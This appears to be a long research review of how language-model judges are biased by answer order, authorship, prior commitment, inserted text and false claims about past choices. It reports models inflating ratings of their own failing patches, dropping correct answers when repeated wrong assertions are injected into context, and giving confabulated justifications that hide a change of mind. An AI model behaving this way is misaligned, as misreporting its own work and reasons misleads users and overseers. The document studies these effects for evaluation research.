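Position bias has been a known problem since developers began using models as judges. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) found it in all the judges it tested, most of which favoured the answer shown first. Shi and colleagues then ran a much larger study with 15 judges from the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama families and more than 150,000 judgments. The judges compared about 40 sources' answers to general questions and software development tasks. The researchers also repeated some prompts three times without changing the order. Capable judges' verdicts changed too little under repetition for chance to explain the changes after the answers were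 swapped.

A judge can give consistent verdicts when a prompt is repeated and still be influenced by the order of the answers. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges from nine developers. Their measures included test-retest reliability, a judge's agreement with itself when the same prompt is repeated, and position bias, which they define as the distance between the first slot's share of wins and one half. Two judges scored above 0.95 on reliability and above 0.10 on position bias, and they would have ranked as the most dependable of the 21 if the only test had been to repeat the same prompts. Qwen 3 8B scored 0.992 on reliability and 0.192 on position bias, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.988 and 0.125.

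The bias figures need caution because swapping the answers changed only 18.9% of Qwen's verdicts on the same questions. If every comparison had a winner, this could move the first slot's share at most 9.5 percentage points from one half, but the reported bias is twice that. Ties may explain the difference, or the calculation may not match the definition. The flip rate, the share of verdicts that change after a swap, is easier to interpret and supports the same conclusion. On JudgeBench, a harder set of 350 pairs with objectively correct verdicts, swapping changed 36.7% of Qwen's verdicts, while its reliability on repeated prompts was 0.979.

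A small average bias can also hide order effects on individual questions. MiniMax M2.7 had a position bias of only 0.020, but swapping the order changed 18.1% of its verdicts on the same questions. Some of these changes were probably random, since its reliability was lower, at 0.888. The rest may have favoured the first slot on some questions and the last slot on others, and cancelled out in the average. Experimenters should therefore report first-slot and last-slot reversals separately.

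Order usually mattered more on harder questions. The median flip rate was 9% on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, and 17% on JudgeBench. For Llama 3.3 70B, it rose from 7.7% to 25.3%. But it fell for the two strongest judges, from 3.8% to 2.2% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 3.5% to 2.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. This is probably because they could choose by correctness on JudgeBench, whereas many open-ended questions have no clearly better answer. That fits the simple model, in which the effect of order depends on how far apart the answers are for that judge.

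The figures for Opus and Gemini also suggest how much the best judges have improved since *J4R* (2025), which described judges' consistency on JudgeBench as close to random guessing. Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, ran the swap test on the same benchmark with decision models, which return probabilities for the options without writing text. The strongest models changed 7.7% to 12.9% of their verdicts, and a small one, Kev-4B, changed 38.6%.

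Reasoning before the verdict may reduce the effect of order. *JudgeLRM* (2025) reports that training judges to reason made them more consistent when the answers were swapped and reduced their bias towards the first answer. Subramanian found that reasoning also raised GPT-5.6's accuracy on JudgeBench from 84.4% to 93.1%. Neither result shows that reasoning helps when little can be worked out. Reasoning can reveal an arithmetic error, but it cannot supply a birthday that the model never learned. Norman and colleagues mostly switched reasoning off, and Buchanan and Foster allowed only a single-letter answer, so their results describe quick verdicts.

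### First slot or last slot

There is no general rule about which slot models prefer. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and a smaller version called R1-70b, with three models that do not reason at length. On pairs where people had preferred one answer, they placed the preferred answer either first or last and measured how often the model chose it. On one of their four preference datasets, Emerton-DPO, the results were:

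| Model | Preferred answer first | Preferred answer last |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 84% | 70% |
| R1-70b | 61% | 72% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 60% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 39% | 93% |

Llama and GPT-4o did better when the correct answer came first, and the other three models did better when it came last. Wang and colleagues conclude that reasoning models favour whichever answer comes last. They suggest that training on long reasoning followed by a conclusion teaches a model to treat earlier text as preparation and later text as the result. To test this, they inserted "wait, wait, wait... let me think about it" between the two answers, and the DeepSeek models shifted further towards the later one. However, the phrase also implies that the second answer came after reflection, so the test mixes the effect of position with that of apparent recency.

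Reasoning probably doesn't explain the whole effect, because DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, had by far the strongest preference for the last slot in the table. If its pairs were all alike, the simple model would put *b* at about −1.5, a much larger slot effect than in the birthday example. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this exception and attribute it to training data that the DeepSeek models share.

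On factual questions, order had much less effect on DeepSeek-R1. Its accuracy in chemistry was 92% with the correct answer first and 91% with it last. For DeepSeek-V3, the effect of order reversed, with accuracy in chemistry at 57% with the correct answer first and 37% with it last. But the factual questions had ten options and the preference questions had two, so the type of question may not be the only reason for the change.

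The number of options alone can change a model's position bias. In *Self-Recognition in Language Models* (Davidson, Surkov and colleagues, 2024), models had to pick out their own answer from a group written by several models. Claude 3 Opus preferred the last slot and Llama 3 8B the first. Gemini 1.0 Pro had no preference between two answers but leaned towards the last ones when there were three or five. Longer answers strengthened any position bias in these three models. Shi and colleagues found only a weak relationship with length, but the judges in their study were choosing the better answer instead of identifying their own, and the relationship may also differ between models.

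Shi and colleagues also found that the favoured slot often changed between tasks for the same judge. Studies that disagree about which slot is favoured may therefore all be correct for their own models, questions and prompts. Anyone running a test should estimate *b* for the model and type of question being tested, rather than assume its sign from another study.

### Causes inside the model

Most language models process two answers differently depending on their order. A causal attention mask lets each token use information from earlier tokens but not later ones, so the model processes the first answer with no information about the second, but can compare the second with the first while processing it. Swapping the answers changes this computation, so the architecture doesn't guarantee the same verdict.

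Models also get information about each token's position from a position encoding. In common versions, the connection between two tokens depends partly on their distance and is often stronger when they are close together. This could favour the last answer because it is closest to the verdict. The mask can have the opposite effect, because it lets early tokens influence the processing of everything after them. Order can therefore affect the verdict, but we can't predict from the architecture alone which position a particular model will prefer.

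Training appears to strongly influence which slot a model favours. R1-70b is Llama 3.3 70B trained further on reasoning text from DeepSeek-R1. On Emerton-DPO, Llama 3.3 70B favoured the first slot and R1-70b favoured the last, although the change was less clear on the other preference datasets. Training can also reduce the bias. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B with several objectives, including a penalty for preferring either of two identical portfolios. Its score rose from 0.84 to about 0.99 on their scale, where 1 means equal treatment of identical options.

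Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, found part of the cause of position bias inside reward models, which score answers during the training of other models. For each bias they studied, they averaged the reward models' internal activity over two contrasting sets of examples and used the difference as a direction. Removing the activity along that direction reduced position bias, but sycophancy was hard to reduce this way. This suggests that the reward models represented position fairly simply, but it does not show that judges that write out their verdicts do the same.

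### A model's own conflicting answers

Few experiments have applied the swap test to a judge's own conflicting answers. JudgeBench provides one of the closest cases, a set of 350 answer pairs in which GPT-4o wrote both the right answer and the wrong one. When GPT-4o judges this set, it is choosing between its own conflicting answers in a fresh context. Norman and colleagues found that it chose correctly 66.7% of the time, excluding ties, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They did not publish a flip rate for GPT-4o on these pairs, but the rate for GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model from the same developer, was 38%.

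*Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) had judges compare their own answer with a competitor's and found that more capable models were less sensitive to order. But it left ambiguous decisions out of its main analysis, which probably removed many of the cases where order mattered most. Jiang and colleagues had models choose among their own answers but measured only accuracy. None of these experiments separated the effect of an answer's position from that of its generation time or a date label.

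Order effects may be larger when a model judges between its own conflicting answers. If a model produces 15 June and 3 July about equally often, it probably has no strong preference between them when it judges, so *d* should be small. If it produces one answer 95 times in 100 and the other once, *d* should usually be larger. A model may judge differently from how it generates, but this prediction is easy to test. The experimenter can ask each original question 100 times, group the conflicting pairs by how evenly the model divides between the two answers, and run the swap test on each group. The frequencies come from the original questions and not from the verdicts, so this also avoids the circularity in Shi and colleagues' measure of quality.

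## Testing whether a model favours the answer it has already given

A swap test presents two answers without indicating which one the model gave first. In an ordinary conversation, the model has usually given one answer before it sees the other. For example, it answers 15 June, and then 3 July comes up in a user's message, a document or its own second attempt. A model with a choice-supportive bias would become more confident in 15 June because it had already given that answer. But a model may also stick to 15 June because the good reasons for that answer still apply the second time. A test therefore has to remove the record of the first answer while leaving the reasons in place.

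### Hiding the first answer

Researchers can hide a model's first answer from it with one edit to the transcript, but they can't erase a person's memory of an answer. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, 2,000 questions about the latitudes of cities, such as whether Ban Pa Sak lies at 16.8 or 25.3 degrees. A second message then asked for a final answer. In half of the runs the transcript showed Gemma's first answer, and in the other half it showed "xx" instead. The second message also included advice attributed to another model, with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%. The researchers made up this advice, so they could choose whether its answer matched Gemma's, contradicted it or was blank.

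Gemma's final answer differed from its first in 13.1% of runs when the first answer was visible and in 32.5% when it was hidden. These are averages over the three kinds of advice, and most of the changes came from opposing advice, which overturned 39.2% of visible answers and 85.0% of hidden ones. Without opposing advice, Gemma never changed a visible answer. When the first answer was hidden and the advice was blank, the averages imply that Gemma changed its answer about 12% of the time, because of random sampling and small differences in the prompt. The difference between this rate and zero is the cleanest measure of the bias.

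Keeping an answer is not a mistake in itself, so the researchers also looked at Gemma's confidence. They rescaled the probabilities it assigned to the two options to match its accuracy on other questions. With the first answer hidden and no advice, Gemma's final confidence in that answer was almost exactly what its initial confidence justified. With the answer visible, its confidence was 21 percentage points too high on average. Seeing the answer gave Gemma no new evidence, because it had sampled that answer from probabilities it could compute again.

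That argument is weaker for models that reason before answering. OpenAI's o1-preview changed its answer 18.1% of the time when the answer was visible and 42.6% of the time when it was hidden. If the first answer came from long reasoning that is no longer in the transcript, relying on it could be sensible, because it is evidence of what that reasoning found.

### Copying and authorship

A model might keep a visible answer by copying it without rereading the question. To test this, Kumaran and colleagues asked Gemma which of two numbers was even, a task it always got right, and replaced its first answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed 74.5% of these planted errors, compared with 8.8% of its own correct answers, so it was still processing the question. Gemma kept about a quarter of the planted errors. The visible answer may not explain all of these, because the figures again average over different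 kinds of advice.

The team also tested whether the bias could arise because text in the context outweighs what a model learned in training. They invented 400 cities and listed their latitudes in the prompt, so that both the first answer and the evidence for checking it were in the context. The bias was about as large as before, with 17.2% of visible answers changed and 33.2% of hidden ones.

The bias disappeared when the prompt attributed the original answer to another model of similar size. Gemma then changed 33.2% of visible answers and 31.3% of hidden ones. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the bias comes from a drive for self-consistency, not from anchoring on any earlier answer. However, the new prompt also included a warning that the other model's accuracy was unknown, while the original prompt had no such warning about Gemma's own answer. The warning alone might have reduced the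 answer's influence. A better comparison would include the same information about accuracy in both prompts.

### How much a contradiction counts

Suppose a model is 80% confident in 15 June, and an adviser that is right 70% of the time says 3 July. By Bayes' rule, the model's confidence in 15 June should fall to:

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.63

The model should therefore keep its answer. Kumaran and colleagues compared Gemma's changes in confidence with this ideal. When the first answer was hidden, opposing advice changed Gemma's confidence by 2.58 times the ideal amount, while agreeing advice changed it by 1.1 times the ideal amount. In the birthday example, a drop 2.58 times the ideal size would leave the model only 37% confident in 15 June and make it change its answer.

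On a question with two options, an adviser that is right half the time provides no information. Yet when such an adviser disagreed with Gemma's hidden answer, Gemma switched more often than not if its initial confidence had been below 77%.

The other models that followed the advice also abandoned most of their hidden answers when it opposed them, but they differed in how much a visible answer protected them:

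| Model | Hidden answers changed | Visible answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 85.0% | 39.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.8% | 39.2% |
| GPT-4o | 87.9% | 83.8% |
| o1-preview | 81.8% | 36.2% |

GPT-4o behaved differently from the other models. Without advice, it changed 35.2% of hidden answers but only 0.7% of visible ones. Seeing its own answer lowered the log-odds of a change by about 4.3 without advice, but by only about 0.3 when the advice opposed that answer. These values are rough because they pool questions of different difficulty. Kumaran and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o's rate of change was already near its ceiling when the advice opposed it, but a ceiling compresses percentages much more than log-odds, so it may not fully explain the drop. Experimenters therefore can't treat commitment as a constant effect that adds to the effects of content and slot.

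### Rating code in the model's own turn

Khullar and colleagues measured ratings instead of changes of mind. They had models write patches for real software problems and rate each patch's correctness on a ten-point scale. A test suite determined whether the patch worked. The model gave its rating in the same response as the patch, in its next turn, or in a fresh context where the patch appeared in a user's message.

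They report the results as AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen working patch is rated higher than a randomly chosen failing one, counting a tie as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means every working patch is rated above every failing one.

Suppose a model rates two working patches 8 and 9 and two failing patches 3 and 5. AUROC is 1 because the working patch has the higher rating in all four pairs of a working and a failing patch. If the model adds one point to every rating, the order does not change and AUROC is still 1. If it instead raises only the failing patch rated 5 to an 8, one of the four pairs becomes a tie and AUROC falls to 0.875.

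AUROC was 0.99 when the model rated the patch in a fresh context, 0.92 when it did so in its next turn and 0.89 when it did so in the same response. The model therefore misordered about 1 in 100 pairs of working and failing patches in the fresh context, and 8 to 11 in 100 in its own turns. This happened in GPT-5's ratings because the model inflated those of failing patches more than those of working ones. General leniency would not explain the errors, because it would leave the order of the patches unchanged.

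The effect also depends on which model wrote the patch. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches as though they were its own, AUROC stayed at 0.99. Similarly, Gemma usually rejected the planted errors in the even-number task, which it would not have produced itself. Tests that plant text in a model's turn may therefore underestimate its bias towards answers it really gave. Experimenters should build conflicting pairs from answers the model actually generated.

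### Stating who wrote the answer

Khullar and colleagues also tested whether explicitly stating who wrote an insecure patch changed how risky a model rated it. The prompt attributed each patch to the model itself, to another model or to nobody. A model's average ratings under the three attributions were typically within half a point of each other on the ten-point scale. This seems to conflict with the experiment on latitudes, where attributing the answer to another model removed the bias.

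The two experiments probably tested different things. Khullar and colleagues put their statements next to a patch in a user's message, where there was no bias to begin with. Kumaran and colleagues denied Gemma's authorship in a setting that had already produced a bias. Their published prompt changes only the user's second message, which suggests that the answer itself stayed in Gemma's earlier turn. On that reading, the results fit together as follows:

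| Where the text stands | Prompt says the model wrote it | Prompt does not name an author | Prompt says another model wrote it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own turn | Bias (Kumaran and colleagues) | Bias (Khullar and colleagues) | No bias (Kumaran and colleagues) |
| User's message | Little effect (Khullar and colleagues) | Baseline (Khullar and colleagues) | Little effect (Khullar and colleagues) |

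The simplest explanation is that a model treats an answer as its own when the answer appears in the model's turn in the transcript. On this account, telling the model that it didn't write the answer can cancel the effect, but telling it that it did write an answer doesn't have the same effect as placing the answer in its turn. This is only a hypothesis, because the table combines different models, tasks and measures. A direct test would place the same answer in the model's turn and in a user's message, and in each position vary only the sentence about who wrote it.

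Until someone runs that test, experimenters studying self-attribution should put the answer in the model's own turn, because adding "you wrote this" to a user's message may have almost no effect. Moving both answers to a fresh context is a safer way to avoid the bias than relying on a disclaimer.

### When the model's favourite is simply better

Research on self-preference usually tests whether a judge chooses its own answer over another model's. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported in 2024 that GPT-4 could recognize its own text, and linked this ability to a preference for that text. But a strong model may choose its own answer because that answer is better. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues point out in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) that early tests did not check for this.

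Later studies have tried several ways to avoid this problem. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compares how different judges rank the same answer to a medical question. If outside judges place an answer third on average and the model that wrote it places it first, the bias is two ranks. A model that ranks its own good answer highly does not count as biased for that alone, because the outside judges rank the answer highly too.

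Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, compared answers of nearly equal quality. Two other models scored every answer, and the researchers kept pairs whose average scores differed by no more than 0.25 points out of ten. Of the 20 models they studied, some systematically favoured their own answers and others disfavoured them. However, the matching is rough, because the two scoring models differed by an average of 0.54 points on the same answer.

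A third approach is to count only cases where the judge's own answer is wrong and the alternative is right. With this method, *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* found that more capable models were more accurate overall but still showed a significant preference for their own wrong answers.

Roytburg and colleagues argue that even this result can be explained without self-preference. A model that gets a question wrong may also struggle to recognize the right answer, whoever wrote the wrong one. To test this, they replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. A preference for the replacement can't be self-preference, so they subtracted it from the judge's preference for its own answer.

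Across reproductions of four earlier studies, this correction accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference. On a reading-comprehension test, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers a 33.5% chance of winning and other models' wrong answers about 41%. Some self-preference remained after the correction. On a set of open-ended requests, the corrected bias was about zero for a Qwen 2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), 4.9 percentage points at 7 billion and 11.9 at 32 billion. Larger models may therefore have a stronger real bias, although this trend comes from one family on one dataset.

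A model wrote both of its conflicting answers, so a preference for its own writing gives it no reason to favour either one. However, Khullar and colleagues cite earlier work that traced self-preference to familiarity, with judges giving higher scores to text that is more predictable to them. If that explanation is right, a model could favour the answer it generates more often, even in a fresh context.

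### Essays about Putin

Defending a position can change what people believe, especially if they feel they chose to defend it. Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) tested this on GPT-4o in *Kernels of Selfhood*. The model wrote an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, or a control essay about the normal distribution. It then rated Putin's leadership and his effect on Russia. The researchers told it that the ratings were an unrelated task and that it should use its broad knowledge instead of the essay. Its ratings still moved about one standard deviation toward the position in the essay.

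In a second study, with 900 runs, Lehr and colleagues varied whether GPT-4o had a choice. They either ordered it to write a particular kind of essay or told it that it could choose freely but that one kind would be more useful. Compared with the control essays, favourable essays raised the ratings by 2.0 standard deviations after an order and 2.7 after a supposed choice. Hostile essays lowered them by 1.4 and 1.8. These standard deviations are smaller than those in the first study because they measure variation within each group. The researchers had another model rate the essays and found that differences in quality did not explain the effect of choice. They conclude that GPT-4o has a functional analogue of a human self.

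Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, dispute this. They repeated the first study three times, with either GPT-4o or the user supplying the essay. The ratings moved towards the essay's position in both cases, so the shift did not require the model to have written the essay. In *Reply to Cummins et al* (2025), Lehr and colleagues deny attributing sentience to the model and say that new data refute the criticism.

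The replications explain the main shift well, but they leave the additional effect of choice unexplained because they repeated the study that did not compare choice with orders. That effect does not require the model to have a self either, because differences in wording could produce it. The choice and order prompts necessarily used different words, and Cummins and colleagues note that small changes in wording can greatly alter a model's output. Testing several phrasings of each prompt would help to separate the effect of choice from the effect of wording.

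The dispute matters for conflicting answers because an earlier answer often comes with an argument. If GPT-4o writes three paragraphs in favour of 15 June and then chooses that date, the paragraphs may have influenced it just as they would have if they had come from another source. Only a comparison with the same paragraphs from another source can show that commitment to the earlier answer played a part. Kumaran and colleagues avoided this problem by using single-letter answers, which contain no argument.

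### Overturning an answer by repeating another

An answer without an argument can also be very persuasive if it contradicts the model. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, asked six small open models questions from seven datasets. They left each model's first answer in the context, inserted six lines that all read "The answer is X", and asked again. X was whichever wrong option the model had rated most likely, and the prompt did not say who had written the lines.

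The models abandoned 66.5% of their correct answers. Attributing the wrong answer to numbered people reduced this rate to 57.4%, while attributing it to a panel of expert professors raised it to 79.4%. When the researchers only asked the models to double-check, they abandoned 10.3% of their correct answers. Six neutral reminders, such as an instruction to review the question carefully, raised this rate to 19.7%, and six lines asserting a nonexistent option raised it to 15.2%.

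Persuasion accounts for only part of the 66.5%. When the six lines asserted the correct answer, the models still abandoned 25.7% of the correct answers they had given, so the inserted text seems to disrupt some answers whatever it asserts. The size of the effect also depends on the format. When two of the models were tested without answer options, a wrong assertion overturned 75.4% of correct answers, but the plain request to double-check alone overturned about 49%.

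In another test with the same two models, a single line overturned 91.6% of correct answers, more than the 74.7% overturned by six identical lines. Hu and Qu suggest that many identical lines begin to look like a disturbance. The models responded more to whether the text looked like evidence than to repetition. In a comparison of labels, they abandoned 98.9% of correct answers when the prompt labelled the lines a retrieved reference and 52.0% when it labelled them an unrelated random string.

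Hu and Qu then asked the models to justify their new answers, and another model sorted the justifications into four categories. When the inserted lines had no stated source, 95.0% of the justifications defended the new answer with arguments about the question. Another 2.9% appealed to people or a consensus that the prompt had not mentioned, and only 1.4% acknowledged that the model had reconsidered.

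Some of these arguments may be faithful, since the inserted lines could have prompted them before the answer changed. But the models switched from correct answers to wrong ones after the lines were inserted, so arguments about the question are unlikely to fully explain the change. The judge's sorting was also imperfect. On 60 justifications, its agreement with a human had a Cohen's kappa of 0.65, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

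### When the earlier answer wins

A model is least likely to change an earlier answer when that answer appears in its own turn and nothing contradicts it. Gemma 3 12B never changed its answer under those conditions, and GPT-4o almost never did. A change is more likely when the context contains a specific alternative, and may happen even if no argument supports that alternative. At least in multiple-choice tests, asking again is much less likely to change the answer than naming a different one.

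Models respond to signs that later text is reliable, but they don't discount unreliable text as much as they should. Gemma followed opposing advice more often when the adviser's stated accuracy was higher, but it also gave way to advisers that were no better than chance. The small models in Hu and Qu's study gave way to text labelled as random.

High initial confidence does not reliably stop a model from abandoning its answer. Gemma was much less likely to change its answer after opposing advice once its initial confidence passed a certain level. Hu and Qu found a much weaker effect. Even when a model had been more than 99% confident in its correct answer, the unattributed lines overturned it 52% to 70% of the time. Initial confidence only weakly predicted which answers would change (median AUROC 0.62). The prompts may explain part of the difference, because they stated the accuracy of Gemma's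 adviser but gave none for the inserted lines.

The content of the answers can still outweigh the influence of commitment and contradiction. Gemma rejected most planted errors when it only had to identify an even number, even though the errors appeared in its own turn. When a model does not know a birthday, it has much less content to rely on, so commitment and contradiction should have more influence.

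These studies did not test how the two influences combine when a model's own answers conflict. If the model says 15 June and later says 3 July, the second answer contradicts the first, but both appear in the model's own turns. The model might defend its first answer, or it might treat the second as a correction. Swapping the two dates in the transcript would not distinguish between these explanations.

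The experimenter can mask answers to make four versions of the transcript, showing both answers, only the first, only the second, or neither. A final message then lists both answers and asks the model to choose between them, with their order varied separately. Comparing each single-answer version with the fully masked one shows how much seeing that answer makes the model more likely to choose it. The version with both visible shows which one the model favours when it has seen both. If the model favours the second answer only when the first is also visible, it is probably responding to the apparent correction. If it favours the second answer by the same margin when only that answer is visible, the contradiction is not needed to explain the result.

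## Telling a model it chose the other answer

The experiments on commitment changed what the transcript showed. In a choice-blindness test, the experimenter leaves the transcript as it is and tells the model something false about it, namely that it chose the answer it rejected. Johansson and Hall needed a card trick to do this to people. With a model, one sentence is enough. For the two birthdays, the procedure is:

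1. In a fresh context, show the model the question and both dates and ask it to choose one. Suppose it chooses 15 June.
2. Copy the conversation to make a test version and a control version.
3. In the test version, remark calmly that the model chose 3 July and ask for its reasons. In the control version, send the same message with the correct date.
4. Sort the test replies into those that object, those that defend 3 July and those that defend 15 June without mentioning a discrepancy. In the control, count how often the model disputes the correct date.
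5. Repeat this with many conflicting pairs, each in both orders, and compare the two versions.

Without the control, a model that disputes every statement about itself would seem to notice every swap. The control also lets the experimenter compare the reasons a model gives for its real choices with those it gives for choices it never made.

The message should name the date itself rather than a label, because a model that confuses "answer A" with "answer B" would appear to accept the swap. It should not praise the other date, since that would test persuasion. Some replies will still be hard to sort, because one that opens with "Yes" may object two sentences later. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) found that when models correct a user's false statement, they often mix agreement with correction, which makes the correction easy to miss.

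### Catching the swap by rereading

The main difficulty is that the model's verdict is usually still in its context, so it can catch the swap just by comparing the date in the user's message with the date in its own earlier turn. An objection therefore shows that the model used the transcript, but not that it has any other access to what it chose.

Wu's 2026 study tested 15 models from eight developers in this way. Each model chose the better reply in each of 200 pairs of chatbot replies. The user then falsely said that the model had chosen the other reply, or correctly said which one it had chosen. In a third condition, the pressure condition, the user named the model's choice correctly but said that the other reply was much better and asked the model to reconsider. GPT-4o-mini classified the models' responses to these messages, and a second model agreed with its classification in 95.8%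 of the false-attribution trials it checked.

Nine of the 15 models accepted the false attribution in at most 1.5% of trials, and the other six accepted it in 4.1% to 33.0%. By contrast, people in the face experiment missed most of the swaps.

Wu then removed the reasoning from the model's first turn and left only its choice. DeepSeek-R1's rate of accepting the swap rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, although the transcript still showed which reply it had chosen. Six models still rejected nearly every swap. Wu concludes that models detect swaps by shallow text matching rather than by monitoring themselves. DeepSeek-R1's result supports this, because a model with a separate record of its choice should not need its old reasoning to catch the swap. But removing the reasoning also removes an argument for the original choice, so DeepSeek-R1 may have accepted more swaps either because they were harder to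 detect or because the transcript gave less support for rejecting them.

Weak preferences were the easiest to swap. Wu counted a model's preference as strong if human annotators had preferred the same reply and weak if they had preferred the other. A model can be sure of a choice the annotators disagreed with, so a better measure would be how often it makes the same choice when asked again. If weak preferences are still the easiest to swap under that measure, choices between a model's own conflicting answers should be among the easiest, since the model often has no firm preference between them.

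When models were pressed with the claim that the other reply was better, their median acceptance rate was 91.4%. (For two models, a coding error combined this pressure with a false attribution.) The pressure had a much larger effect than telling a model that it had already chosen the other reply. However, the two rates measure different things, because a model that accepts a false attribution gives reasons for a choice it never made, while one that gives way to pressure can truthfully say that it has reconsidered.

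Deleting the reasoning is not enough to make the swap harder to catch, but hiding the verdict as well would leave the model nothing to check the claim against. An experimenter could instead have the model judge 20 conflicting pairs in one conversation and then misstate one early verdict. The original verdict would still be in the conversation, but the model would have to look for it. This would be closer to the human experiments, although a failure to notice the swap might only show that the model is poor at finding details in long texts.

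### The same swap with human annotators

Wu also tried the swap on 50 people recruited online. Each compared 20 pairs of chatbot replies. For four of the pairs, Wu showed them the reply they had rejected on the next page, told them they had chosen it and asked them to justify the choice. They noticed 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%.

At first, Wu's coding counted every justification that did not mention the swap as confabulated. A second analysis traced what each one referred to:

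| What the justification fitted | Number of swaps |
|---|---|
| It said that the reply was not the one selected | 18 |
| The reply the person had really chosen | 69 |
| The substituted reply | 42 |
| Either reply, because it was too vague | 71 |

People wrote 182 justifications that missed the swap, and only 42 of these (23%) clearly described the reply they hadn't chosen. More described the reply they had chosen, as if the person had written from memory without reading the page closely. As in McLaughlin and Somerville's pension experiment, people often missed a swap without making up reasons for the choice they hadn't made.

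The 9% isn't directly comparable with the models' results, because the people could no longer see their original choice and the models could. A fairer comparison would hide the original choice from the models too.

Annotators' choices matter because developers use them to train reward models. Wu deliberately swapped some of the labels in such training data. In the smaller of two reward models, swapping about 16% of the labels halved the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected replies, but swapping even 30% lowered accuracy on the usual test by only 4.5 percentage points.

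### Is there a record besides the text?

A model could do better than rereading if it kept a record of its choice outside the transcript. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) told two open models to secretly choose one of ten options and reply only "DONE". When later asked what they had chosen, the models gave answers spread across the ten options. The models could not have been remembering a choice, because the transcript was identical in every run and the same text always puts the model in the same state. When the prompt instead stated which option was the secret choice, the models gave it about 99.9% probability.

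Shkolnikov also let the models pick an option at random and kept that choice in the transcript. Their later answers followed it in about 99% of cases, as did their explanations of why they had chosen it. So in the birthday case, if a model happens to pick 15 June and the experimenter deletes that verdict, nothing is left to distinguish this run from one in which it picked 3 July.

However, a model has more to go on than the text. While reading a prompt, it computes internal activity at every token, some of which reflects what it is likely to output next. Later tokens can draw on this activity, so a model could compare an answer in its own turn with the answer it had been likely to give. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) looked for evidence that models do this.

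Lindsey showed Claude models a sentence and asked what word came to mind. He wrote a random word, such as "bread", as their reply, then asked whether they had meant to say it or it was an accident. The models typically called it an accident. He then repeated the conversation but added a pattern of activity associated with bread while the model was processing the sentence, before the planted reply. This pattern was the model's recorded activity when asked about bread, minus its average activity for other words.

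With the pattern added, Claude Opus 4.1 disowned the word less often across 50 combinations of sentence and word. It also made up an explanation of why the word had come to mind. It stated the explanation confidently in one case, but in the bread example it started to explain and then backed away, apparently because the explanation was so strange.

Three checks help rule out simpler explanations. Adding the pattern for an unrelated word did not have the same effect, so the disturbance alone was not responsible. Adding the bread pattern only during the later question did not produce the effect either, so the activity before the reply mattered. Lindsey also tested whether the models could still copy out the sentence correctly, to check that the added pattern had not overwritten it.

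A model could judge whether an answer was its own by rereading the sentence and working out again what it would have said, or by using its activity from the first time. Lindsey argues that some models partly do the second, since changing the earlier activity changed what they claimed to have intended. The experiment does not fully separate the two, because a model that works out the answer again may also use the altered activity at the sentence's tokens. The model could copy the sentence, so it still had the words, but it might have come to associate the sentence with bread. Lindsey stresses that such abilities are unreliable. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and weaker in the other models.

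A later experiment used activity from real prompts instead of an artificial pattern. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) asked Llama 3.1 70B to think of a food and describe it, and then to report whether someone else had written the beginning of its answer. When they started the answer with "Haggis is", the model usually reported the interference. The reports almost disappeared when they replaced the stored activity from the user's question with activity from a question specifically about haggis. After the model had freely described another food, the haggis activity could also make it report interference that had never happened. This worked for all eight topics they tried.

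Replacing the activity had an effect even when it was done after the model had finished its answer, just before the model reported on that answer. So the model seems to make the comparison only when someone asks about the answer. However, the replaced activity also represented the user's question. The model may have compared its answer with what the user seemed to have asked for, and a description of haggis fits a question about haggis whether or not the model intended to write it.

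Even a reliable check of this kind would not be a memory of a choice, because the activity before an answer can show what the model was inclined to say but not which option the random draw then produced. If a model favours 15 June over 3 July by 55 to 45, its earlier activity fits both dates almost equally well. The check would be most useful when the planted answer is one the model would hardly ever give, like "bread", and least useful for a pair of the model's own conflicting answers.

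### Rewriting the verdict

An experimenter can also rewrite the model's earlier turn so that the transcript matches the false claim. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this with harmless preferences, such as whether a model prefers independent or blockbuster games. They used only preferences that a model stated consistently across seven phrasings of the question. In one version, they inserted an earlier turn in which the model argued for the opposite preference, asked the model for a final answer, and then asked whether any of its earlier text had come from someone else.

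Claude Opus 4.5 never questioned whether it had written text that was really its own. In 28% of the cases with an invented turn, it returned to its usual preference but still said that it had written the turn. In another 4%, it identified the turn as foreign but kept the preference stated in it. A model that returns to its usual preference may just be answering the question again, so experimenters have to measure separately whether it identifies the substitution and whether it keeps the substituted preference.

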